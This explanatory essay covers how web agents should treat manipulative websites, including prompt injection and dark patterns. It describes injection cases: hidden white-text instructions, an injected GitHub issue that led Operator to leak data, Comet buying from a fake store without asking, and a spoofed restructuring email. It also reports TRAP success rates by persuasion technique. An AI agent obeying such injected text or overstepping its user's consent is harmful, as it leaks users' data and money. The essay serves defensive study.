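# When an AI agent should distrust a website that manipulates people

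## What an agent can trust a website for

A web agent is an AI model that operates a web browser to carry out a task for someone. It searches, compares products, fills in forms and sometimes pays. According to *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a test of agents on deceptive web pages, the most prominent kind today runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Shoppers use AI for advice far more readily than they let it spend. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while only 23% trusted generative AI to handle a transaction for them.

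Most of the pages that agents read are meant for human visitors, and site owners design some of them to push those visitors into spending more or deciding faster. This is manipulation when it works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. Other pages contain text meant for the AI model. A prompt injection is text that someone places in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to a phishing email that targets an AI instead of a person.

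Agent makers already treat prompt injection as a security threat, but it is much less settled whether an agent should be as wary of a fake countdown clock. The answer depends on what the agent would trust the site for.

### From a request to a click

The model controls the browser only through a program that developers call the harness, which passes information to the model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes this as a loop. The developer sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking a certain point or typing some words. The harness performs them in order and sends back a screenshot of the result. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same loop for Claude, the company's model, in which the developer's application turns each action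 Claude outputs into a real mouse movement or keystroke.

The information an agent's model receives at each step depends on the agent's design. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites. At every step, its model receives the task, the permitted actions and rules, a written history of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note about the last action. The model then returns a thought and a single action.

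An agent can read a page as an image or as text, and some agents do both. When the page is an image, the model outputs the coordinates of the spot to click. When it is text, the harness turns the page's code into a numbered list of elements, and the model selects an element by its number. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, for instance, a search button appears as the word "button", its label and a short reference.

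How an agent reads a page affects which tricks can reach it. White text on a white background does not show in a screenshot but can turn up in the text version of the page. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a paper on securing web agents, Iqbal (2026) assumes that content hidden from view may still reach the model. An agent can also miss parts of a page that still have an effect. Many agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. A form can contain a hidden field that does not appear in that outline, but the browser still submits the field with the rest of the form.

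Agents also make mistakes when nobody is misleading them. Han discovered that a mismatch in image sizes had put every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates. Even after this and many other fixes, the agent scored only 57 out of 100, though the contest rules limited it to an older model. An unwanted purchase therefore does not prove that a page manipulated the agent, because the agent's click may have missed the intended box.

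### The request and the page arrive together

A language model has a harder time than a person in telling a web page's words from its own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, which are word fragments. The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and whatever the agent has fetched from the web. Developers divide it with labels, including one for the user's words and another for the output of a tool, such as a browser. The tool label is supposed to mean that the model may use the content as information but should not follow instructions in it.

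A web page's contents can reach an agent in the same kind of message as the user's instructions. In Anthropic's browser tool, the developer's application returns the page's contents in a user-turn message, in a block labeled as a tool result.

Such a label is a convention that the model has learned to follow, and the model can fail to follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a properly built database keeps commands and data in separate channels, so it cannot run what a customer types into the "name" box as a command. A language model has no separate channels and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that labels and written warnings are useful engineering but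 do not create a hard security boundary.

The harness also discards information about who wrote what. A browser tracks where a page's documents and frames come from, but Iqbal observes that once the harness has flattened the page for the model, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. By the figures Iqbal cites, 92% of pages carry material from at least one outside party, and a typical site in the top thousand draws on 66. So trusting "the site" may mean trusting the shop, its advertisers and the strangers who wrote its reviews.

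### An air fryer for under $100

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a good air fryer for under $100. (This example adapts a task from Cuvin and colleagues, in which a pop-up urges the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it is gone forever.) The agent searches and opens three pages.

One is a review page that ranks ten air fryers. Nearly every product name is an affiliate link, which pays the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. The headings repeat the phrase "best air fryer" more often than readers need, which is a sign of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of shaping pages to rank higher in search results. A newer practice, generative engine optimisation (GEO), shapes pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them.

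Another is a shop that sells a well-reviewed fryer for $89. A clock on the product page counts down from ten minutes, and at checkout a box for a $15 warranty is already ticked, which would bring the total to $104 and exceed the user's limit. Both may be dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. Cuvin and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern only if it is deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and part of the interface itself. A clock that restarts from ten minutes whenever the page reloads would almost certainly qualify, but one that marks the end of a real sale would not.

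The last page compares kitchen appliances and looks ordinary, but it contains a prompt injection. This is a line of white text on the white background, instructing AI systems to recommend one brand and leave out the others.

### Authority, belief and dealing

An agent can trust a page in at least three ways. It can follow the page's instructions (authority), accept its claims (belief), or act through it by clicking, paying or handing over data (dealing).

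Only an agent's principals, the people and organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow, have authority over it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how it wants its models to behave, names three: Anthropic, the businesses and developers that build on Claude, and users. A website is not a principal, and under the constitution Claude should treat any instructions it finds in search results or documents as information, not as commands. OpenAI's guide similarly counts only direct instructions from the user as permission.

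A site's quality gives it no authority over the agent. A respected consumer magazine has no more right to redirect the user's purchase than the page with the white text does. The user can, however, tell the agent to follow a site's instructions. If the user says "follow the steps on the manufacturer's returns page", the agent follows them because the user asked it to, and that request doesn't cover steps the user did not have in mind.

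Belief, by contrast, comes in degrees and should vary with the topic. The passage of the constitution under which web content cannot command Claude also addresses accuracy, calling for "appropriate skepticism" toward unreliable websites and allowing Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool. The shop in the example is an excellent source on its own price, because it sets the price and the checkout page will soon confirm it. It is a much poorer source on whether the fryer is about to sell out, because that claim helps to sell fryers and customers can't check it.

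Whether an agent should transact with a website depends on what its user could lose. OpenAI advises developers to have an agent confirm with the user immediately before it completes a financial transaction. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, even if the form is never submitted. Iqbal recounts how researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details without asking and completed the purchase within seconds. The fake store didn't need to give Comet any instructions, because Comet was already following its user's request to buy the watch.

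The agent can grant any one of the three without the other two, as these variations on the errand illustrate:

| What the agent does | Authority | Belief | Dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the shop's $89 price for comparison, then buys elsewhere | Withheld | Granted | Withheld |
| Buys from the shop, though it thinks the countdown is false | Withheld | Withheld, as to the countdown | Granted |
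| Compares fryers by the review page's checklist because the user asked it to, but ignores the page's scores and links | Granted, on loan from the user | Withheld | Withheld |

An agent can also trust some parts of a website and not others during a single visit. At the shop, it should probably believe the $89 price, untick the warranty, and not treat the "Buy now!" banner as an order.

Keeping the three apart is harder in practice, partly because many buttons on web pages are worded as commands. An agent that refused to press "Continue to checkout" because websites may not give it orders couldn't complete a purchase. An agent presses that button because the user's task calls for it, and the wording only describes what the button does.

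The more serious problem is that a website can change what an agent does by changing what it believes, without giving it any order. In one run that Cuvin and colleagues report, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the air-fryer pop-up without clicking its button. Later, while comparing the products, it recalled the pop-up's wording as a possible sign that the fryer was worthwhile, and chose that fryer. The model believed the pop-up only a little, but that was enough to decide the purchase. A defence that only stops web pages from giving commands would not have prevented this, because the model was not following a command.

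### How much suspicion, and about what

To avoid such mistakes, an agent could disbelieve everything on a page with a countdown clock, but it would then reject true claims as well. If the $89 price was real and the agent pays $97 for the same fryer elsewhere, it has made a false positive, which means distrusting a sound site or claim. A false negative is trusting an unsound one, such as accepting the review page's top pick when the size of the commission decided the order.

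People dealing with a salesman adjust how much they believe him to his competence and motives, rather than believing or rejecting everything he says. This is called vigilance. Its aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the source is right on that kind of question. Suppose shops' listed prices are accurate 99 times in 100 and their "only two left" notices 40 times in 100 (both numbers are invented). A well-calibrated agent would then trust the price on a page much more than the stock notice on the same page.

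How much one bad sign should lower an agent's trust in the rest of a page depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears on unreliable sites than on reliable ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fake clocks appear on 30% of unreliable shops and 10% of reliable ones. The ratio is three, so a fake clock is a moderate reason for doubt. If they appeared on 30% of both, the ratio would be one, and a fake clock would be no evidence that the shop was unreliable, even though it would still be manipulative.

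Should an agent be as suspicious of content aimed at people as it is of text aimed at models? That suspicion could concern the website's authority, belief in its claims, or dealing with it. A website has no authority of its own, whether or not it manipulates its visitors, so the dispute is about belief and dealing. Whether an agent should doubt a shop's claims because it fakes its deadlines depends on whether such a shop is also more likely to misstate its prices or the quality of its goods. Whether the agent should be more wary of dealing with the shop depends on whether the shop is more likely to harm the user once the agent has clicked and paid, even if every price on the page is true.

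## Text that gives orders to the model

The white text on the comparison page works only if the agent obeys it. An agent that doesn't take instructions from web pages will ignore the text without having to work out who wrote it or whether the page is honest. In principle this makes prompt injection easier to handle than the fake countdown clock, although models still get it wrong.

Attackers can plant instructions for AI agents on the many respectable websites that let strangers post reviews, comments and profiles. An agent that reads such a page while working for a user may follow those instructions instead of continuing the user's task. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, describe how a researcher named Rehberger planted an injection in a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's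 Operator agent read the report and went to a website the attacker controlled, which extracted private user data.

### Why the owner's reputation is irrelevant

GitHub's reputation offered no protection, because anyone can post an issue there. The rule that pages have no authority over the agent also applies to text written by the site's owner. If agents made an exception for trusted sites, attackers would know where to post their instructions.

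Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude over giving it strict rules. But it thinks rules can make sense where mistakes would do serious harm, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Prompt injection seems to meet all three conditions. A model that obeys a single injected instruction can leak a password, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

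The user loses little under this rule, because if a page describes a step that would help, the agent can still take it for that reason.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 classes web content as a "conversational input", along with documents, search results and tool outputs. The category also includes the results that one copy of Claude returns to another copy that assigned it a task. None of these inputs has authority over Claude, including the results from another copy, which Anthropic has good reason to consider fairly reliable.

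A model can take an instruction into account without obeying it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but it should consider that the email contains them when deciding how to help. If the email asks for a form by Friday, for instance, Claude can tell the user about the deadline.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, including web pages, are at the bottom with quoted text, at a level labelled "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions at that level unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them.

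The rule has been stable since the first version of the Model Spec in 2024, which already required models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI published its latest version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties became more prominent, going from one example in 2025 of how a model might end up with the wrong goal to one of three main categories of risk.

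Unreliable content calls for judgement, so both companies' documents treat it differently from instructions. Anthropic does not specify how skeptical Claude should be of a poor website, but it says it might issue more specific guidelines on weighing search results.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that before using a tool, a model should consider how trustworthy the tool is and who is at the other end. It warns against destinations that seem unreliable or request information the task does not need. In one example, a user gives a social security number while asking about a tax credit, and the model finds a page that recommends putting the number into a web address for an instant check. The correct response is to keep searching and point the user to official sources.

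The 2026 version adds a section on how models should use context, including files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, models should weigh how useful this material is against the risk that it is outdated or that they have misread it.

### When an attack resembles office email

A model can refuse a page's orders only if it recognises them as orders from the page. Such orders used to be fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks as simple as adding direct instructions to a Wikipedia article, which models often followed without question. As models improved, attackers turned to social engineering, the tricks swindlers use to talk people out of money or secrets.

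In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack disguised as a colleague's email about a restructuring. The email listed some routine chores and included a claim that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to another system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

Some security products place a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate malicious text from normal text. OpenAI reports that these filters usually miss attacks of this kind, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email's wording can be ordinary, so the filter would need information showing that nobody had given the permission.

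OpenAI therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed and tries to limit the damage. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but hears from customers all day, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats to get one. A sensible employer trains the worker and also caps the refunds the system will pay out, which limits how much a successful liar can get.

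OpenAI decides where to put such caps using source-and-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. On the air-fryer errand, the sources include the white text, the customer reviews and the advertisements, and the sinks include the address form and the payment button. A developer can put a check in front of each sink even though nobody can clean up every source on the web.

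ChatGPT has such a check, called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. If it finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. In most of the attacks that OpenAI knows of, the model refuses before this second line of defence is needed.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warns that confirmation requests for trivial actions could train users to approve everything.

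Guarding the sinks also works better against theft than against bad advice. Suppose the white text leads the agent to recommend a worse fryer. No secret leaves the conversation, and the money goes to a real shop for a product the user approved, so a check on payments will not catch the bad recommendation.

### TRAP

Korgul and colleagues built TRAP, short for Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark, to measure how persuasive wording affects injections. They used working copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, and wrote 18 ordinary tasks, such as reading out the details of a calendar event. They planted text in places that outsiders can edit. Each text contained a button or link to an unrelated site, and an attack counted as successful if the agent clicked it.

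Each text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. This produced 35 texts and 630 pairings of text and task for each model. Across six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack present | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
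| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

LLaMA's low figure is probably not a sign of good judgement, because an agent that fails at most ordinary tasks may also fail to reach or click the attacker's button.

How often the attacks succeeded depended on their wording. The success rates here are calculated from the counts that Korgul and colleagues report, with 540 runs for each principle. Social proof, an appeal to what other people do, succeeded 32% of the time. Scarcity, the principle behind countdown clocks, succeeded 24% of the time, and appeals to a shared identity 18%. Among the techniques aimed at models, a fixed string of text at the end of the message did best, at 31%, and blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions did worst, at 15%. The low rate for blunt commands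 fits OpenAI's observation that simple overrides have become much less effective.

TRAP does not show how much persuasion adds, though, because every text used some persuasion. Other features had larger effects. When Korgul and colleagues tested matched pairs on the email site, Gemini clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links, and two other models clicked 46% and 6%. On the calendar site, changing at most a fifth of the text to mention the user's task also raised successes from 7 to 39 out of 210. That test used one of the two most vulnerable tasks, and the researchers caution against generalising from it.

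All six models date from 2025, and newer ones resist these attacks better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that ten templates modelled on TRAP never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The paper gives the newer models as one likely reason, but does not present the result as a refutation. It used different websites and did not compare buttons with links.

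### The case for equal suspicion

These findings suggest an argument for treating all manipulative content alike. Attacks on models borrow techniques that people use on each other, and an agent often can't tell whom a text was meant for. "Most customers choose this" could come from a shop's sales department or from an attacker. If the agent can't tell them apart, it has no grounds for treating them differently, so it should be as suspicious of a sales pitch as of an injection.

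Injections do borrow persuasion techniques used on people, but they are dangerous because they divert the agent from the user's task. In TRAP, the persuasive text surrounded a button unrelated to that task. An agent could avoid the button by comparing it with the user's request, even without noticing the persuasion. An agent can handle the shop's pre-ticked warranty the same way, whether the shop designed the box to catch people or software.

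The agent also usually cannot tell whom a text is meant for. Exceptions include text that addresses AI systems by name and text that is hidden from human readers (which may itself be evidence about the site). But attackers who write like colleagues or salespeople leave no such sign, so a defence that depends on identifying the audience would fail against them.

A website's text has no more authority over an agent when it is written for people than when it is written for AI. "Buy now!" is no more binding from a shop addressing customers than from an attacker addressing models, so it would be a mistake for the agent to refuse only orders aimed at AI.

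The argument doesn't extend from orders to claims. The flat rule gives orders on a shop's page no authority, and an agent that follows it can still buy the fryer. But an agent that disbelieved every claim on the page couldn't shop, because the price, capacity and delivery date it needs are all claims.

The agent should probably judge every claim by the same standards, no matter who the audience is. A defender of equal suspicion could adopt this weaker position, but it amounts to ordinary vigilance and doesn't settle how much the agent should believe a shop that fakes its deadlines.

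The flat rule does apply to claims about authority. The restructuring email gave an order and also claimed that the assistant had permission. An agent can reject that claim without investigating the sender, because only a principal can give permission, and a principal doesn't give it through an email from someone else. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude can be less wary if such a message only asks it to be more careful, since it would agree to that request from anyone.

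Most false claims have nothing to do with permission. Suppose a page carries a false notice that the manufacturer has recalled the $89 fryer and replaced it with a $99 model. The notice contains no order, but if an agent believes it, buying the $99 model is sensible from the user's point of view. The lie benefits the seller as much as a successful injection would. The pop-up that influenced Gemini's choice of fryer worked in much the same way, by supplying a reason.

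### Orders that an agent may have to carry out

The agent sometimes has to decide what to believe before it can decide whether to follow an order. "Click here to continue" is usually harmless, but some of TRAP's injections imitated this kind of step. In one, the location field of a calendar event held a notice claiming that the reader had to accept some terms before viewing the content. If the notice had been true, clicking would have been the right way to do the task.

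The rule about authority can't settle whether the legal notice in the calendar event's location field was true. The agent could have checked by reading the event without clicking the link, or by noticing that the link led to another site. A location field is also a strange place for a legal notice. The success of the reworded attacks on the calendar site suggests that agents often click without checks like these when a step merely sounds relevant.

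A shop's terms of use cannot direct the agent, but they may bind the user, who could lose an account by breaking them. If the terms forbid purchases by automated software, a careful agent would tell the user before going further. It would do this for the user's sake, and also because Anthropic, for one, expects Claude to consider the interests of people who are not its principals. The agent can ignore a clause requiring AI assistants to recommend the shop's products, because ignoring it harms nobody. Ticking "I agree" may commit the user to something, so the agent should read the terms with that in mind.

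Help pages are harder to handle because the user may tell the model to follow them. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask whether the user really means those steps. The user did delegate authority to the page, but presumably only to the version the company wrote. The model can notice the problem only by judging what a real IT department would ask for.

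Text from a stranger can arrive inside the user's own message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward it to an outside address. The model should write the summary, point out the instruction and not follow it unless the user repeats it. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should generally check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

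The 2026 Model Spec calls for similar caution even when there is no suspicious instruction. In an example that KIberblick describes, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. The supplier may have switched banks. The user has authorized the agent to pay the bill, but the agent doesn't know whether the new account belongs to the supplier.

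## Persuasion and dark patterns aimed at people

The rule that web pages have no authority over an agent does not cover pages that try to influence visitors without giving orders. Much of this influence is harmless. A shop that publishes independent test results for its air fryer wants to sell fryers, but the results are still a good reason to buy one. To make an agent suspicious of manipulation but not of all salesmanship, its makers need some idea of where manipulation begins. Philosophers and interface designers have both tried to define manipulation, but neither group has agreed on a single definition.

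### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do without forcing them. Rational persuasion does this by giving them reasons. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. Deception causes people to believe something false. A website can deceive them with a false statement, a misleading one or an omission.

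Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the attempts. One account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, that account covers very little, because even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers a shop's practice of listing an overpriced deluxe fryer only to make the next model down look cheap.

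But most of us would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though people usually notice them. Websites use them too. Some pop-ups offer a discount in exchange for an email address and label the button for declining "No thanks, I hate saving money". Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) call this confirmshaming in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, a study of shopping websites. They do not class it as covert, because anyone can see what the wording is for. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview.

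Another account treats manipulation as trickery. Trickery includes deception, which produces a false belief, but also covers producing other faulty states of mind, such as unwarranted guilt or close attention to something that hardly matters. A false countdown fits this account well. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential view but rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that some manipulators trick nobody. For example, a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it.

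The pressure account explains the teenager's case. It places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who isn't convinced of a drug's value takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. A subscription that customers can cancel only by telephone also exerts pressure, because cancelling is possible but tiresome. The account doesn't cover tricks that exert no pressure, such as a pre-ticked box, and most of its proponents claim that it describes only some manipulation.

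In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the accounts by defining manipulation as working either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition suits websites, which use both methods, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing a mistake, in which the victim either adopts a faulty belief or emotion or gives in against their better judgement.

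Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people real reasons. By that standard, a shop could manipulate its customers without intending to deceive anyone, for example by trying twenty banners and keeping whichever sold the most fryers without asking why it worked.

Some philosophers doubt that a precise definition of manipulation is worth the trouble. Anne Barnhill argues that it often matters more to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. This seems the right advice for an agent, which can untick the $15 warranty without deciding whether the ticked box counts as manipulation.

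### How the design literature defines dark patterns

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. He illustrated it with a list of examples from shopping and travel sites. Colin Gray and colleagues later grouped these into broader categories, such as nagging and obstruction, and then merged ten competing lists into one hierarchy. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 16 types of dark pattern taken from that work.

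Mathur and colleagues define a dark pattern as a design choice that benefits an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives. Several photographs of a product, or a promise to accept returns, also help a shop to sell, but they aren't dark patterns under this definition because they don't subvert the customer's decision.

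The same study lists five characteristics that a dark pattern may have, alone or in combination:

- **Asymmetric:** it makes some options harder to take than others, as when "accept cookies" is a large button and the refusal is on another page.
- **Covert:** it conceals the effect it has on the user's choice.
- **Deceptive:** it causes false beliefs.
- **Information-hiding:** it obscures or delays something the user needs to know.
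- **Restrictive:** it removes options, for instance by letting people register only through a social media account.

The definition that Cuvin and colleagues use requires intent, so it excludes forms that are merely badly designed. That is fair to web designers but of limited use to an agent, which can't observe anyone's intentions. The user who pays for an unwanted warranty loses $15 whether or not the designer intended it. An agent can more easily apply the test that Mathur and colleagues use, because it compares what the page steers toward with what the user would want.

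### The six types in research on agents

Mathur and colleagues sorted dark patterns into seven categories. Cuvin and colleagues merged urgency with scarcity, which work similarly, and tested agents on the resulting six. A dark pattern of any type can affect what a person believes, what they choose, or how much effort a choice takes. Most of the examples here come from the shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale*.

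**Sneaking** adds costs, products or commitments without clear consent. One flower shop put a $3.99 greeting card in the cart that the shopper hadn't asked for. Another revealed a $2.99 "care and handling" charge only on the last step before payment, and a wine seller offered an $89 membership without making it obvious that the fee recurred every year. Sneaking mainly interferes with the customer's choice, because the shop chooses first and treats silence as agreement. The delayed charge and the hidden renewal also mislead the customer about the price.

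**Urgency** creates time pressure or a fear of missing out by influencing what people believe about how long an offer or product will last. One clothing shop showed a 60-minute countdown for an offer that remained valid after the countdown ended. Another shop told visitors "You just missed it" about every sold-out product, including ones that had sold out days before.

**Misdirection** uses wording or appearance to steer people toward one option, often without causing a false belief. Examples include confirmshaming and a garden shop's option to decline marketing emails, which worked but was grey and looked disabled. A trick question, however, such as one that asks people to tick a box if they do *not* want emails, causes a false belief about what the tick means.

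**Social proof** influences what people believe others are doing, and therefore what they believe about quality. A message like "35 people added this item to cart" is useful if it is true. But some shops used a random number generator to produce the number of people "currently viewing" a product, and a second-hand clothing site invented the names and home towns of recent buyers.

**Obstruction** makes an option hard to carry out. A typical case is a membership that customers can join online in a minute but can cancel only by calling customer service. One shop disclosed the phone requirement only in a PDF of its terms. Even customers who fully understand the requirement may put off the call.

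**Forced action** makes people do something they don't want to do before they can do what they came for. For example, a shop may make them create an account to buy a single item. This affects both the effort a task takes and the choices people have. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, there was always a way around the demand, but the agent had to find it.

The boundaries between the types are loose. Cuvin and colleagues classify pre-ticked extras as sneaking and preselected premium options as forced action, while Mathur and colleagues classify a preselected expensive bouquet as misdirection. For an agent, the type matters less than whether the design affects what the agent believes or how the transaction works. An agent can deal with a false stock notice by not believing it. Disbelief is not enough when a warranty box is pre-ticked, because the agent will buy the warranty unless it unticks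 the box, or when the agent has to cancel by telephone.

### Persuasion that looks like manipulation

Many honest messages use the same techniques as dark patterns, so an agent that reacted to the technique alone would distrust much reliable material.

If the price of a fryer really will return to $119 on Sunday night, the deadline is a reason to buy sooner, and showing customers a countdown to it is ordinary persuasion. Mathur and colleagues nevertheless counted every countdown timer as a dark pattern, reasoning that a timer hurries some people without their realising it, so their count includes accurate timers.

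A countdown clock can be accurate and still manipulative. Suppose a shop really does raise its price after ten minutes, but only to keep customers from comparing prices elsewhere. The deadline pressures them even though nothing on the page is false. An agent should believe such a clock, but it might reasonably still advise its user to shop elsewhere.

A charity's photograph of a hungry child appeals to the emotions. So do many moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, which relies on people imagining themselves on the receiving end of their actions. Under the trickery account, an emotional appeal isn't manipulative if the emotion fits the facts, as pity for a hungry child does. The charity's appeal would become manipulative if the charity had staged the photograph or falsely claimed that this child would go without dinner unless the reader gave tonight.

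Health agencies put frightening pictures on cigarette packets, often for people who already know that smoking kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such pictures as not obviously manipulative, even when they add no information. The danger is real, so the fear is appropriate. If an agency exaggerated the danger, it would be manipulating smokers for their own good. Philosophers disagree about when that is wrong, but an AI agent collecting facts doesn't have to decide, because an exaggerated risk is inaccurate whatever the motive.

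Framing is harder to deal with because it can change a decision without exaggerating anything. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Both statements are true, and a doctor has to say one of them first. An agent reporting such a figure can at least give both the survival rate and the death rate.

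A labelled advert discloses who paid for it and therefore what it is for. Cuvin and colleagues exclude advertising from dark patterns because law and convention restrict deceptive advertising. That is a little generous, since some adverts give no information and rely on association, as when a cigarette brand used a vigorous cowboy. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp have argued that such adverts can manipulate people, whereas Robert Arrington holds that advertising very seldom does. The label only discloses the motive, so an agent that reads "sponsored" above a claim about battery life still has to find out whether the claim is true.

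Defaults are perhaps where persuasion and dark patterns are hardest to tell apart. A shop that preselects its cheapest delivery relies on the same inertia as a shop that preselects a warranty. Under the definition in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, only the warranty counts as a dark pattern, because a fully informed customer would probably keep the cheap delivery and remove the warranty. A form has to start with something selected, as shops sometimes argue, but that doesn't excuse every selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a packed train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but it would still be wrong for one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

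### How common dark patterns are

Published estimates of the share of websites that use dark patterns range from 11% to 97%. Most of the difference probably comes from which sites the researchers visited and how they looked for the patterns.

The low figure comes from Mathur and colleagues, who used a commercial classifier to find shops in a list of about 361,000 popular websites and kept those in English. On 11,286 shops, their program opened product pages, put goods in the cart and headed for the checkout, saving the text on the way. Software grouped the text into 10,277 clusters, which the researchers searched for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 shops, or about 11%. More popular shops were more likely to have them.

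The researchers also tested whether the timers and notices were false. Their program revisited the shops every four hours for five days, and 157 of the 393 countdown timers (40%) proved deceptive because the clock restarted with the same offer or the offer continued after time ran out. Some of the other timers may also have been deceptive, since a clock set for a week would not have run out during the check. The researchers could show only 17 of the 632 low-stock notices to be false, but they excluded shops whose stock figures never changed. Eight of the 17 shops with false notices generated their figures with third-party software, including popular plug-ins for Shopify, a service for building online shops. Across all types of pattern, the researchers identified deceptive ones at 183 shops (under 2%).

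Consumer authorities found dark patterns far more often in 2024. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) organised a sweep from 29 January to 2 February, in which officials from 27 authorities in 26 countries examined the websites and apps of 642 traders that sold subscriptions. ICPEN (2024) reported that 75.7% of the traders used at least one dark pattern and 66.8% used two or more. In a parallel sweep, privacy regulators tried to protect their personal data or find privacy information on more than 1,000 websites and apps. They met at least one dark pattern on about 97% of them, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

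The 2019 program read only text, so it was likely to miss tricks that depended on colour or layout. It also failed to reach the checkout, where hidden charges tend to appear, on about a third of the product pages in a trial. The officials in the sweeps could look at a whole page and see how hard it was to refuse or cancel something. They also chose places where dark patterns are easy to find. Subscriptions make it easy to hide renewals and obstruct cancellation, and nearly every website has a privacy choice that it can make difficult.

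The studies also used different thresholds for counting a pattern. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, described the subscription sweep's findings as "possible" dark patterns. Dark patterns may also have become more common between 2019 and 2024, but the studies differ too much to tell.

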